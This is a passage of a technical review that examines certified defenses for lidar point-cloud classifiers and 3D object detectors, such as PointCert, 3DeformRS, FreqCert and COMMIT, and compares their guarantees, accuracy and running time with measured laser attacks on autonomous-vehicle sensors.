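Zhang and colleagues divided ModelNet40 clouds of 10,000 points into 400 groups of about 25 points each. They report 79 per cent certified accuracy against an attacker who adds, deletes or modifies any 50 points, compared with 0 per cent for both PointGuard and Gaussian smoothing. For a mixed attack of that size, the right label has to lead by at least 200 of the 400 votes. Without a defense, adding or modifying a single point substantially reduced accuracy.

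PointGuard's zero follows from its settings. Zhang and colleagues used subsamples of 256 points to bring PointGuard's clean accuracy close to PointCert's. With n = 10,000 and k = 256, q and q′ fall below one half at 27 points, so PointGuard could not have certified any object at 50 points, however good the classifier was.

Comparing defenses at matched clean accuracy is sensible, but it is odd that PointGuard needed 256 points to match the accuracy PointCert reached with 25. With k = 25, a unanimous PointGuard vote would certify against about 270 modifications, compared with at most 100 for PointCert's 400 groups. Zhang and colleagues report that PointGuard's clean accuracy was much lower for very small k and attribute this to error in estimating the vote. With 10,000 subsamples, however, estimation shifts each vote share up or down by little more than two percentage points. It seems likelier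 that the base classifiers differed in how well they learned from tiny subsamples.

PointGuard's published result also looks stronger as a share of the cloud, since its 30 points out of 2,048 are 1.5 per cent, while PointCert's 50 out of 10,000 are 0.5 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues trained PointCert's base classifiers on only half of the training objects, keeping the rest for another experiment, so the two papers don't show which method is better at a given group size. PointCert's clearer advantages are that it is deterministic and faster. It needs 400 small classifications per object, compared with PointGuard's 10,000, and Zhang and colleagues measured less than 0.51 seconds per object.

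Of the three ways tested to obtain the base classifier, training it on groups worked best, and using an ordinary classifier unchanged worked worst, as it did for PointGuard. Putting a completion network in front of an ordinary classifier ranked between them. The network fills in the missing parts of the object from the 25 or so points in a group. This option suits a customer who buys a trained classifier and cannot retrain it.

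PointGuard did better than PointCert in one test, where an attack deleted thousands of points. PointCert's groups shrank and became hard to classify, whereas PointGuard could still draw as many points as before. An engineer who expects mainly deletion attacks might therefore prefer PointGuard.

### Rotations and deformations

A rotation moves nearly every point, so it exceeds any budget on the number of points moved, and usually a budget on total distance as well. If the points of a 1,024-point object lie half a unit from the axis, a turn of 10 degrees moves each by 0.087 and gives a total distance of 2.8, well beyond the 1.55 in the earlier example. But the angle alone describes the whole change, so *3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) smooths over the angle instead of the coordinates.

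Their method turns the cloud by random angles between −λ and λ, classifies each version and takes a vote. If the attacker has already turned the cloud by θ, the range of angles shifts by θ, and only a share θ/2λ of the old range drops out at one end. The winner can lose at most that share, and the runner-up can gain at most that share. The label is therefore safe for every rotation smaller than

θ = λ(p₁ − p₂)

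With λ = 30°, p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.05, the certificate covers 25.5 degrees. For other deformations, such as twisting, tapering and shearing, Pérez and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the deformation's few parameters and use the radius formula from Gaussian smoothing. Adding ordinary noise to all the coordinates is a special case of this method.

The table gives the average certified radius for rotation about the vertical axis, converted from radians, and for total distance. CurveNet is the newest of the four networks and the most accurate on ModelNet40, but not on ScanObjectNN. Clean accuracy is that of the network without smoothing.

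| Network | ModelNet40: clean | Rotation | Total distance | ScanObjectNN: clean | Rotation | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 85.9% | 151° | 0.09 | 71.4% | 17° | 0.10 |
| PointNet++ | 90.0% | 83° | 0.07 | 83.5% | 22° | 0.05 |
| DGCNN | 90.0% | 74° | 0.10 | 78.0% | 18° | 0.05 |
| CurveNet | 93.8% | 44° | 0.08 | 81.5% | 29° | 0.08 |

PointNet's average of 151 degrees on ModelNet40 comes from training on rotated objects, which none of the other networks had. It had no such training on ScanObjectNN, where its average fell to 17 degrees, the lowest of the four. When Pérez and colleagues trained PointNet++ and DGCNN on rotated, shifted or twisted objects, certified robustness to the same transformation rose considerably, and clean accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

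These averages are somewhat inflated because, for each object, Pérez and colleagues kept the largest radius found over several noise levels. Each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier, and a deployed system would have to choose one before seeing the object.

3DCertify, the main alternative to 3DeformRS, calculates the range of values that each layer of the network could produce under any rotation up to a given angle, instead of sampling. Its guarantee is deterministic, but the ranges widen as the number of points grows, so it certifies fewer objects. For rotations of 3 degrees and a PointNet trained on rotated objects, 3DCertify certified 93.5 per cent of correctly classified objects with 64 points and 37.1 per cent with 1,024. The figures for 3DeformRS were 97.8 and 100 per cent, with a failure probability of 0.001 per certificate. 3DeformRS was also faster, taking about 40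 seconds for each noise level on 64-point clouds with rotations of 10 degrees, compared with about 89,000 seconds for 3DCertify on the same processor.

*TPC* (2022) uses transformation-specific smoothing, which also fits the smoothing to the kind of transformation. Its certified accuracy for rotations about the vertical axis was 84.2 per cent up to 20 degrees, 83.8 per cent up to 60 degrees and 81.3 per cent up to 180 degrees, which covers every possible heading. DeepG3D, the method it was compared with, reached 81.8 and 81.0 per cent at the two smaller angles and could not handle the largest.

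Another option is a network whose output doesn't depend on rotation. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compared ten architectures on five kinds of data. The rotation-invariant ones were the most stable under rotation, and for two of them any change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But they were among the least stable under noise on four of the five kinds of data. Robustness to rotation is therefore weak evidence of robustness to shifted points, and even weaker evidence of robustness to a laser that adds 500 points. Rotation certificates are more useful against a badly mounted sensor or an object at an unfamiliar angle.

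### A certificate in the frequency domain

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025), a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, presents FreqCert. FreqCert again uses total distance as the budget, but it votes over subsamples instead of adding noise. Like the PWAVEP filter, it links neighbouring points into a graph and uses the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian as frequencies. It keeps the 128 lowest frequencies and finds the one at which each point responds most strongly. It then divides the frequencies into 32 bands and draws 128 points for each, favouring points whose strongest frequency lies near the middle of the band. A classifier labels the 32 subsamples, which Zhou and colleagues call slices, and FreqCert outputs the majority label.

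The certificate depends on each point's margin, which is the distance it would have to move to change bands. If the points move only a small total distance, few of them can change bands, so few slices change. The argument is that the majority holds as long as no more than 15 of the 32 slices change.

On ModelNet40, FreqCert certified some objects up to a total distance of 0.12, while Gaussian smoothing certified none beyond 0.02. If the change is spread evenly over 1,024 points, a total of 0.12 lets each point move by 0.004, which is less than a centimetre on the scaled car. Reducing the slices to 32 points raised the limit to 0.14 but lowered certified accuracy at small distances, and increasing them to 256 points had the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues report clean accuracy only as a point on a graph, where it is lower than the undefended network's. Under a gradient attack with a total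 distance of 1.25, about ten times the largest certified distance, FreqCert with PointNet scored 78.9 per cent, against 74.8 for DUP-Net and 74.1 for IF-Defense.

FreqCert's comparison with Gaussian smoothing is not convincing. At the experiment's noise level of 0.5, a radius of 0.02 corresponds to a p₁ of only 0.516, so the correct label barely won a majority even on the best objects. Liu and colleagues used the same noise and reported clean accuracy similar to PointGuard's. The base classifier in the FreqCert experiment did poorly most likely because it had not been trained on noisy objects. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* used smoothing to certify distances of up to 0.8, and the averages in *3DeformRS* were between 0.07 and 0.10 on the same dataset.

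FreqCert's proof has a more serious problem. In PointGuard and PointCert, a subsample without attacked points is identical to one from the clean cloud, so its vote cannot change. In FreqCert, a slice may contain the same points even if all of them have moved. The classifier then receives a different input, and the proof does not rule out a different label. The proof also treats the frequencies as fixed, although they depend on the graph, which changes when the points move.

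The algebra has errors too. One step assumes that 2x + x² is smaller than x/2 for small x, which is false for every positive x. Another multiplies by √K, where K is the number of frequencies, when it should divide. Correcting that step alone would make the radius 64 times smaller when K is 128, so a certified distance of 0.12 would become about 0.002. FreqCert may still be a useful empirical defense, but its certified figures should not count as guarantees unless someone repairs the proof.

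### One object at a time

All of these results are for point clouds that contain a single object, already separated from its surroundings. A detector also has to find each object, which a certificate for the label doesn't cover. Certifying the bounding boxes requires further steps.

Objects on the road also have far fewer points than those in the tests. The car at 20 metres returns about 500 points. Dividing them into groups of 25 gives PointCert 20 votes, and even if all agree, the certificate covers at most 10 additions or 5 modifications. PointGuard with k = 16 could cover up to 21 additions. A car at 60 metres returns at most 60 points, which is enough for only two PointCert groups and lowers PointGuard's limit to 2 additions. These figures assume that the classifier can recognise a car from 16 or 25 points measured from one side, which is harder than recognising a complete computer model.

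Certification can even help an attacker, because a phantom object can receive a valid certificate. If 500 false points form a convincing car, a classifier that receives only those points will probably label almost every subsample a car. The certificate then correctly guarantees that a few more changes would not alter the label. This guarantee covers only clouds that differ from the input by at most r points, and the true scene, an empty stretch of road, differs by all 500.

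## Certificates for detectors

A detector's certificate must guarantee that, under every attack within the budget, the detector still reports each real object it found before the attack, keeps each box close enough to its object, and adds no phantom objects. A classifier's certificate guarantees only that one label still gets the most votes, and that kind of vote does not work for lists of boxes.

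Suppose a detector runs on three noisy copies of a frame that contains one car and one pedestrian, and returns a list of objects for each copy. The first list has a car at 20.1 metres, then the pedestrian. The second has the pedestrian, then a car at 19.9 metres. The third has a car at 20.0 metres, the pedestrian, and a faint second car at 45 metres. A majority vote over whole lists fails because no two lists match, although all three contain the same car. Voting entry by entry also fails, because the first entry is sometimes the car and sometimes the pedestrian.

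### The median of a box coordinate

Chiang and colleagues treat the detector as a function that outputs numbers, and smooth each number separately. Take the distance to a car's rear bumper. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the detector on each copy, sorts the resulting distances and reports the median. Let h_p(X) be the value below which a share p of these outputs falls, so that h_0.5(X) is the median. If the attacker changes the input by a total distance of less than ε, then

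h_a(X) ≤ h_0.5(X + δ) ≤ h_b(X), with a = Φ(−ε/σ) and b = Φ(ε/σ)

The proof reduces the number to a yes-or-no question, whether each noisy copy gives a value below a given threshold. For any threshold, the argument behind Gaussian smoothing of classifiers limits how much an attack can change the share of copies below it. When the attack budget ε is half the noise level σ, a is 0.309 and b is 0.691, so the median under attack lies between roughly the 31st and 69th percentiles of the clean copies. If the clean distances are normally distributed around 20 metres with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the attacker can move the reported distance only to between 19.9 and 20.1 metres.

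An average would give a much weaker guarantee, because its bound depends on the whole range of possible outputs. For a car in the middle of a region 70.4 metres long, the same budget would allow the average to lie anywhere between 21.7 and 48.7 metres, even if all the clean copies agreed to the centimetre. Averaging can still help against particular attacks. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) averaged 20 noisy runs of software that predicts where other vehicles will go. In their most favourable case, retraining with noise and averaging cut the error under the mildest attack from 4.99 to 0.49 metres, but raised the error without an attack from 0.12 to 0.38 metres.

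### From single numbers to lists

The medians are useful only if the same position in the list refers to the same object in every noisy copy. Chiang and colleagues first group the boxes into bins by class and by location on a three-by-three grid over the image. Within each bin, they sort the boxes by position and fill the unused places with infinity. An extra dog box in one noisy copy then doesn't change the list of cars.

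The infinities also make it possible to certify that an object is present or absent. Suppose a bin contains at most one car, and the attack budget is half the noise level. If at least 69 per cent of the noisy copies report the car, the 69th percentile is finite, so no attack within the budget can empty the bin. If fewer than 31 per cent report anything, the 31st percentile is infinite, so no attack within the budget can make a phantom car appear there. Between these thresholds, the method certifies neither presence nor absence.

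To certify a box, the method takes the lower and upper bounds on its four image coordinates, forms the 16 boxes that combine them, and keeps the lowest IoU with the true box. It treats the class as a fifth number and certifies it only if its two bounds are equal. Certified recall is the share of true objects whose worst-case IoU passes the threshold. Certified precision is the number of objects that pass divided by the largest number of boxes that an attack could produce, so a possible phantom box lowers the score even if nobody has found an attack that creates it.

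The results are for camera images only. Chiang and colleagues tested YOLOv3, a widely used image detector, on 5,000 photographs, with 2,000 noisy copies of each. Its average precision was 48.66 per cent without smoothing and 32.04 per cent with it, and its certified average precision was 4.18 per cent. The perturbation budget was 1.44 times the noise level. At that budget, the certificate uses about the 7th and 93rd percentiles of the outputs on the noisy copies, so nearly all the copies had to agree. Certified average precision was 1.24 per cent without bins and 0.44 per cent without a network that removed most of the noise before detection.

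A direct attack on the smoothed detector reduced recall by only 1.1 per cent. The paper concludes that the detector is probably much more robust than the proof can show. That may be right, but the attack may have been weak because it estimated each gradient from only five noisy copies.

### Why a whole frame is too large

The total distance of an attack grows with the square root of the number of points moved. Moving 100,000 points by 2 centimetres each gives

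√100,000 × 0.02 m ≈ 6.3 m

For the budget to be half the noise level, σ would have to be 12.6 metres, which would scatter every car across the street. With a more tolerable σ of 25 centimetres, the budget is 25 times the noise level and requires percentiles too extreme to estimate with any practical number of copies. At the confidence that Chiang and colleagues chose, 2,000 copies cannot establish a percentile more extreme than about the 0.6th. That corresponds to a total distance of about 63 centimetres, or 2 millimetres per point.

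The total perturbation is smaller if the attacker can reach only one car. Moving its 500 points by 2 centimetres each gives an L2 norm of 45 centimetres, which requires about the 4th and 96th percentiles at the same noise level. The resulting certificate might be useful for a car that the detector locates very consistently. Like Gaussian smoothing of classifiers, it still would not cover a laser that adds or deletes points.

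### COMMIT: certifying a car that turns or moves

The most developed certificate for 3D detection avoids the problem of scale by covering a narrower kind of change. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) considers a vehicle directly ahead. The attacker chooses either its rotation, up to 30 degrees either way, or its distance, between 10 and 15 metres, and both the camera image and the point cloud change accordingly.

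Rotating a car by 30 degrees can move its corners by more than a metre. For 500 points, the L2 distance can reach about 28 metres, which is far too large for one smoothing certificate. The method therefore divides the range of angles into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees and issues a certificate for each. Within one step, no point on a car 4.5 metres long moves by more than about 4 millimetres, so the L2 distance for 500 points stays below 10 centimetres. The guarantee for the whole range is the weakest of the 600 certificates.

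The two sensors need different amounts of noise because pixels and metres are different units. Let σₓ and σₚ be the noise levels for the image and the point cloud. Let Mₓ and Mₚ be the largest distances, in each sensor's data, between any allowed version of the scene and the nearest version on the grid. The lower percentile for a median is then

a = Φ(−√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²))

and the upper one has a plus sign in front of the root. Although the theory allows two noise levels, the main experiments used the same number for both sensors, 0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for shifting.

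The certificate covers both detection and position. For detection, it proves that the highest confidence score of any box labelled as a vehicle has a median that stays above 0.8. For position, it bounds each of the seven numbers that describe a box, and uses those bounds to find the smallest possible intersection with the true box and the largest possible union. Dividing the first by the second gives a lower bound on the IoU.

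This bound is conservative. Suppose a car is 4.5 metres long and only the box's position along that length is uncertain, by 20 centimetres either way. In the worst case, the box sticks out by 20 centimetres at one end and the IoU is 0.91. The formula gives 0.84 because it subtracts an overhang at both ends, even though the box cannot stick out at both ends at once.

The proof also assumes that, within each tiny step of the grid, the two most different versions of the scene are the ones at the step's ends. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that this is hard to prove and supports it with measurements on simulated images. The assumption is riskier for lidar, because as a car turns, a ray can move off its edge and hit a wall 10 metres behind it. That one ray would add 10 metres to Mₚ, 40 times the noise level, which is too much for any useful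 certificate.

### What COMMIT achieved in simulation

Huang and colleagues trained and tested five detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. The training set had 3,500 frames from one virtual town, and the certification set had 62 scenes for each kind of change, from 15 places in the same town. The scenes differed in the colour of the car ahead and in whether they included buildings and pedestrians. All five detectors scored 100 per cent on the unattacked test, which was much easier than KITTI, where the four that use lidar score between 78 and 86 per cent. For each step of the grid, the method ran the detector on 1,000 noisy copies, or 600,000 per scene for rotation. The overall confidence was 95 per cent.

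The table gives the share of scenes that passed under rotation. "Detection" requires a score of at least 0.8, and "IoU" requires an overlap of at least 0.5. The last column shows how the smoothed detectors did against a search for the worst angle in 0.01-degree steps.

| Detector | Sensors | Detection certified, ±30° | IoU certified, ±10° | IoU certified, ±20° | IoU certified, ±30° | IoU under attack, ±30° |
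|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.81% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.23% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54.84% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.00% | 100% | 69.35% | 53.23% | 98.39% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | both | 99.71% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The paper's headline figures, 100 per cent certified detection and 53.23 per cent certified IoU, come from different detectors. FocalsConv always reported a vehicle with high confidence, but none of its boxes had a certified position. This is possible because the detection certificate uses the most confident vehicle box anywhere in the frame, without checking that it lies on the car ahead. CLOCs had a certified position in 33 of the 62 scenes and a certified score in 31. These groups could overlap in as few as two scenes or as many as 31, so between 3 and 50 per cent of scenes had both certificates.

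A zero in the IoU columns can have two causes. For FocalsConv at 30 degrees, the search found a damaging angle in every scene, so there was nothing to certify. MVX-Net passed the same search in every scene, so its zero comes from bounds that were too loose. MVX-Net's 99.71 per cent for certified detection is probably a mistake, because no whole number of scenes out of 62 gives that figure and it exceeds the 93.55 per cent that the same smoothed detector achieved under attack.

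Huang and colleagues conclude that detectors with both sensors are more robust than those with one, but the evidence is mixed. SECOND's detection score of zero depends on the threshold of 0.8. The appendix of the earlier version reports that at a threshold of 0.5 and up to 25 degrees, SECOND was certified in every scene and CLOCs in 67.74 per cent. SECOND also had the better certified IoU at 20 degrees, if its figures are right. However, a second table in that appendix, covering 15 of the scenes, gives SECOND a certified IoU of 0 per cent at 10 and 20 degrees, which cannot be true if SECOND was certified in all 62 scenes.

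The IoU threshold matters even more. Under rotation, every detector's certified share fell to zero at a threshold of about 0.6, which is below the usual standard of 0.7 for vehicles.

When the car ahead could be anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away, MVX-Net had the highest rate of certified detection, at 85.48 per cent of scenes. Only CLOCs had any certified IoU, at 48.39 per cent. Huang and colleagues stopped at 15 metres because all the detectors' performance dropped sharply there, which suggests that the simulated training left them weak at distances where real detectors work well.

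The certificate does not cover laser attacks, because it applies only to frames that result from rotating or moving one real car, and a frame with 500 false points is not one of them. It also sets no limit on extra boxes, so it does not provide the third guarantee, that no phantom appears.

### Votes over two sensors

A literature search found no published certificate for a lidar detector against added or removed points, with or without a camera, although one may exist. The closest result, *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), is for a different task. *MMCert* extends PointGuard's voting over random subsamples to several sensors. It draws a separate subsample from each sensor's data and proves that the winning label stays the same when up to a stated number of elements are added, deleted or modified in each. With a single sensor, the rule reduces to one like PointGuard's.

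Subsampling each sensor separately lets the engineer keep fewer elements from the sensor that is easier to attack. Wang and colleagues tested this on road segmentation, where a network uses a camera image and a depth image to label each camera pixel as free road or not. Both images have 465,750 pixels. In their main setting, each of 100 subsamples kept 9,000 camera pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. If the camera image is untouched and all 100 subsamples agree on every pixel, the theorem guarantees the labels against changes to up to about 175 depth pixels.

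Segmentation avoids the problem with lists because each pixel has a fixed place and exactly one label. But it requires hundreds of thousands of certificates at once, any of which could be wrong by chance. Wang and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni method, a statistical correction that tests the clearest votes first and abstains on the rest. This keeps the chance of any wrong certificate in an image below 0.1 per cent. A certificate for the empty space in a driving frame would need a similar correction.

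### Extending point votes to a frame

The following analysis applies the rules of PointGuard and PointCert to detectors that nobody appears to have built. It assumes unanimous votes, so real limits would be lower.

The simplest extension runs a detector on thousands of random subsamples, each containing k points from the whole frame. It divides the road into cells of 2 by 2 metres, about 1,400 of them in the area that *VoxelNet* covers, and takes a vote across the subsamples on whether a car is centred in each cell. Overlapping cells would help with cars near a boundary, where the vote would otherwise split. A certified "yes" means that an attacker cannot hide the car, and a certified "no" means that an attacker cannot make a phantom car appear, so this design could in principle address two of the three promises.

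The difficulty is that subsampling leaves too few points on each car. For a 100,000-point frame to withstand 500 added points, the subsample size k can be at most about 138, and a real car with 500 points would then keep 0.69 of a point on average. Changing the size of the frame does not help, because PointGuard's rule works only if subsamples contain an average of at most about 0.69 added points. A real car with as many points as the attacker adds is thinned at the same rate, so it also keeps at most 0.69 of a point on average. Subsampling can therefore protect a car only against an attacker who adds far fewer points than the car has.

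With k = 3,200, the car keeps 16 points on average, and the certificate covers at most 21 added points anywhere in the frame. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the certificate would cover the deletion of about 190 points, but not all 500.

The other option is to vote using only the points inside a cropped region. False points elsewhere in the frame then have no effect, so the budget applies to each region separately. If an ordinary detector proposes the regions, an attacker who suppresses the proposal hides the car before any vote, and the certificate covers only the labels of proposed regions. Fixed, overlapping tiles across the whole road avoid this problem but require many more votes.

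Random subsampling works badly in nearly empty tiles. If a tile contains 40 points from the road surface and the classifier receives 16 of them, at least one of two false points will appear in more than half the subsamples. The tile version would therefore protect least against phantoms on open road, where they are most dangerous. In whole-frame voting, points from the rest of the scene dilute the false ones.

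PointCert's group voting does not have this weakness. An empty group can vote "no car", so the limit does not shrink when the tile contains few real points. The table gives the largest number of added points that each version could cover if ties count as "car".

| Version | Car with 500 points | Empty road | Which added points count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame, random subsamples of 3,200 | 21 | 21 | all in the frame |
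| Fixed tiles, random subsamples of 16 | 21 | 1, with 40 road points | those in the tile |
| Whole frame, 20 groups | 10 | 9 | all in the frame |
| Fixed tiles, 20 groups | 10 | 9 | those in the tile |

Fixed tiles with group voting look like the most promising of these. The number of groups could depend on a tile's distance from the sensor, which an attacker cannot change. A car at 10 metres returns about 2,000 points, enough for 80 groups of 25 and a limit of 40 added points, but a car at 60 metres would still fill only two groups.

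All four versions assume a network that can recognise a car from 16 to 25 points on one side without mistaking equally sparse hedges and walls for cars. Thinning makes these mistakes harder to avoid because it removes the solid shadow behind each object, which could otherwise help to reveal a phantom. As with single objects, the vote would also certify any phantom that the network mistakes for a real object.

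A vote on cells also does not settle the second promise, since it fixes a box's position only to within a cell. Percentiles could narrow the position further. If a share q of the subsamples contains no false point, the median of a box coordinate under attack must lie between the clean percentiles 1 − 1/(2q) and 1/(2q). In the whole-frame version with k = 3,200, five added points give q = 0.85, and the median stays between about the 41st and 59th percentiles. At the limit of 21 points, the range widens to the 1st and 99th percentiles, so the box could be almost anywhere the detector placed it in the clean thinned frames.

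## Comparing the guarantees with measured attacks, and their cost

No published certificate appears to cover any laser attack that researchers have carried out on a lidar. The first three rows of the table list measured attacks, and the rest list certified attack budgets.

| Attack or defense | Kind of change | Number of points | Region | Does a proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser injection, stationary VLP-16 | added or modified | 6,575 | 83° sector | no |
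| Laser injection, VLP-32c at 60 km/h | added or modified | 676 | 6.6° sector | no |
| Laser removal, AT128 | deleted or scattered | every return, about 7,500 rays on a 64-beam lidar (arithmetic) | 20° sector | no |
| PointGuard | added, deleted or modified | 30 of 2,048 | one isolated object | yes, for the label |
| PointCert | added, deleted or modified | 50 of 10,000 | one isolated object | yes, for the label |
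| Gaussian smoothing | shifted | all, up to a total distance of 0.8 | one isolated object, scaled to a cube of side 2 | yes, for the label |
| MMCert | depth pixels changed | about 175 of 465,750 | whole image | yes, for road labels, if the camera image is untouched |
| COMMIT | real car turned or moved | all of the car's points | one car ahead | partly, for score and position |

PointCert's attacker changes 50 points, only half a per cent of the object that the classifier has to recognise, whereas a 500-point phantom has as many points as a whole car. It is misleading to equate the two because the phantom is also half a per cent of a 100,000-point frame.

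### How small the subsamples become

A unanimous PointGuard vote withstands r added points only if more than half of the subsamples contain none of them. For a frame of 100,000 points and subsamples of k points, this means

C(100,000 + r, k) / C(100,000, k) < 2

Each of the k points multiplies the ratio by roughly 1 + r/100,000, so k can be at most about ln 2 / ln(1 + r/100,000). For r = 1,000 false points, the limit is 0.693 / 0.00995, which rounds down to 69.

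The table gives the result for four attack sizes: the 200 points that older papers assumed, the 1,000-point upper limit of the hardest class in *ATLAS*, the 4,200 points from *PLA-LiDAR*, and the roughly 7,000 that Nagata and colleagues give for the strongest laser attack. All the entries are calculated, since nobody appears to have run this defense on a driving frame.

| False points added | Largest subsample | Average points left on a car with 2,000 | Average points left on a car with 500 | Subsamples with no point from the 500-point car |
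|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 346 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 69 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 71% |
| 4,200 | 16 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 7,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 95% |

If the false points replace existing returns, the limits are almost the same: 345, 68, 16 and 9.

A subsample of 346 points has about one point for every degree of the lidar's turn, and most of them lie on the road and the buildings. A detector could not recognise a car from one or two points. The calculation also assumes that every subsample votes "car", but 18 per cent of them contain no points from the car, so a unanimous vote is possible only if the network reports cars without evidence. At 69 points, most subsamples miss the car, so the majority vote would be "no car" even on a clean frame, and any certificate would guarantee that wrong answer. Liu and colleagues could use subsamples of 16 points because all 16 came from the object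 they were classifying.

PointCert's groups have the same problem. A unanimous vote needs at least two groups for every added point, so 200 false points require 400 groups of 250 points, and 7,000 require 14,000 groups of about 7. The 500-point car would average 1.25 points per group with 400 groups and almost none with 14,000.

### Cropping the cloud to one region

Cropping removes the road and the buildings, so more of each subsample comes from the car, but it concentrates the false points in the crop just as much. If a crop contains 500 points from a real car and r false ones, the share of single-point subsamples without a false point is 500/(500 + r), and the share is smaller for larger subsamples. With 200 false points, a certificate is possible only for subsamples of one or two points. With 500, the share is at most one half, so no subsample size gives a certificate.

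If the crop around a phantom contains no real points, as can happen on dark asphalt more than 50 metres away, the vote certifies the phantom.

Better voting rules would not solve this, because there is a limit that applies to every method that sees only the points of one frame. Take a frame with a car ahead and the same frame without it. Suppose the two differ by D points, counting each modified point once. If a detector certifies "car" on the first frame against r₁ changes and "no car" on the second against r₂, then

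r₁ + r₂ < D

If the sum reached D, the attacker could produce one cloud within the budget of both frames, and the detector would have to give two different answers for it.

For the car at 20 metres, D is about 500, so a detector that protects equally against phantoms and missed cars can certify at most 249 changes. At 60 metres, D is at most 60 and the limit is 29. Both laser injections in the first table exceed these limits. At 10 metres, where a car returns about 2,000 points, a detector could in principle be certified against the 676 changes of the attack at driving speed, but no existing method comes close.

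The limit assumes an attacker who can place points anywhere. A proof could exceed it by relying on something the attacker cannot copy, such as the exact distance of each point, although better equipment may make the attacker more precise.

### When every return is gone

If an attacker removes all the returns from a car, the resulting frame can be identical to one where the attacker removed all the returns from the same sector of an empty road. A detector given only that frame must produce the same output in both cases, so it cannot be guaranteed to tell whether a car is there. At most, the frame can justify an alarm that treats the sector as occupied, but natural gaps in the returns would also trigger it.

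Earlier frames may still show the car, but current detectors make little use of them. When Zhang and colleagues added their memory module to PHiM, the success rate of the 20-degree removal attack fell only from 99.90 to 99.87 per cent.

A guarantee based on memory would need a limit on how far the hidden car can have moved. If the car can brake or accelerate at 8 metres per second squared, then after half a second it could be 1 metre from where constant speed would have put it, after one second 4 metres, and after three seconds 36 metres, unless it stopped first. Removal attacks can last much longer than three seconds. Memory also does not help detect a car that first comes into range after the attack has begun.

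To use old frames, the vehicle also has to know its own movement. Nagata and colleagues attacked three localization methods that relied on lidar alone and caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in all three, which is more than the width of a typical lane. Wheel and inertial sensors would be safer for tracking movement, because a laser aimed at the lidar does not affect them.

A second sensor is more promising, but the guarantee depends on how the vehicle combines the two. If the vehicle reports an object whenever either the lidar or the camera finds it, an attacker who blinds only the lidar cannot hide an object that the camera sees, but a phantom object in either sensor is enough to stop the vehicle. If both sensors must agree, a phantom in one sensor is rejected, but an attacker can hide a real object by hiding it from just one of them. With three sensors, such as lidar, camera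 and radar, a majority vote withstands the loss of any one, provided the other two each find the object on their own and the attacker cannot reach them. Merging the features inside one network, as LoGoNet does, gives no such protection.

### What the defenses cost in accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the KITTI detectors' clean mAP by only about two points on average, and BAFT did not lower it at all.

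Adding noise reduces accuracy much more. The camera detector that Chiang and colleagues smoothed lost about a third of its average precision. Point clouds may be affected more than photographs, because noise moves the points themselves, whereas in a photograph it only changes the colour of pixels. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) certifies labels for the parts of an object, such as a chair's legs. Relative to the unsmoothed network, its method did worse on point clouds than on images and needed more samples. According to the paper, this is because a shifted point can land on a different part of the object, which changes its correct label.

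The loss of accuracy also depends on the kind of noise. Schumann and colleagues added noise to the recorded paths that a network called ADAPT uses to predict where vehicles will go. At their highest noise level, noise in the positions raised the average error on unattacked simulator data from 1.17 to 6.58 metres. A comparable amount of noise in the vehicles' control inputs, which keeps the paths drivable, raised it to only 1.39 metres. The equivalent for a lidar might be noise along each ray instead of in all directions. The resulting certificate would cover only shifts along the rays, which are the only shifts that laser attacks cause.

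Voting over subsamples lowers PointGuard's clean accuracy only slightly on isolated objects, but on a whole frame, the subsamples in the table above would reduce accuracy to almost zero.

### What they cost in time

At ten frames a second, all processing for a frame has to finish within 100 milliseconds. The table gives the run counts from the papers and marks as "arithmetic" every figure calculated from them for a driving frame.

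| Defense | Clean score before and after | Runs of the network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, eight lidar detectors | mAP 72.1 → 70.2 | 1 per frame | no addition after training |
| APC filter, PointNet | 87.6% → 86.6% | 1 per object | 0.002 s per object; 0.2 s per frame (arithmetic) |
| Median smoothing, camera detector | AP 48.66 → 32.04 | 2,000 per image | each run would have to take 0.05 ms (arithmetic) |
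| PointGuard | slightly lower | 10,000 per object | each run would have to take 0.01 ms (arithmetic) |
| PointCert | lower with more groups | 400 per object | under 0.51 s per object; up to 5.1 s per frame (arithmetic) |

If one run of a lidar detector takes 20 milliseconds, five runs fit between two frames. Two thousand runs would take 40 seconds, during which the lidar would record 400 more frames. COMMIT's 600,000 runs per scene would take more than three hours.

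Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a critique of certified defenses, that the runs are independent, so any number of processors can share them. That helps in a data centre, but in this example a vehicle would need 400 processors to complete 2,000 runs in time. Batching, which *TPC* uses to speed up its certificates, reduces the time per run, but probably not several hundredfold.

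Subsamples are smaller than full frames, so each run is faster, but 10,000 subsamples of 346 points contain as many points as 35 full frames. PointCert needs less computation because each point belongs to only one group. The 5.1 seconds in the table is based on the assumption that PointCert's running time grows in proportion to the number of points.

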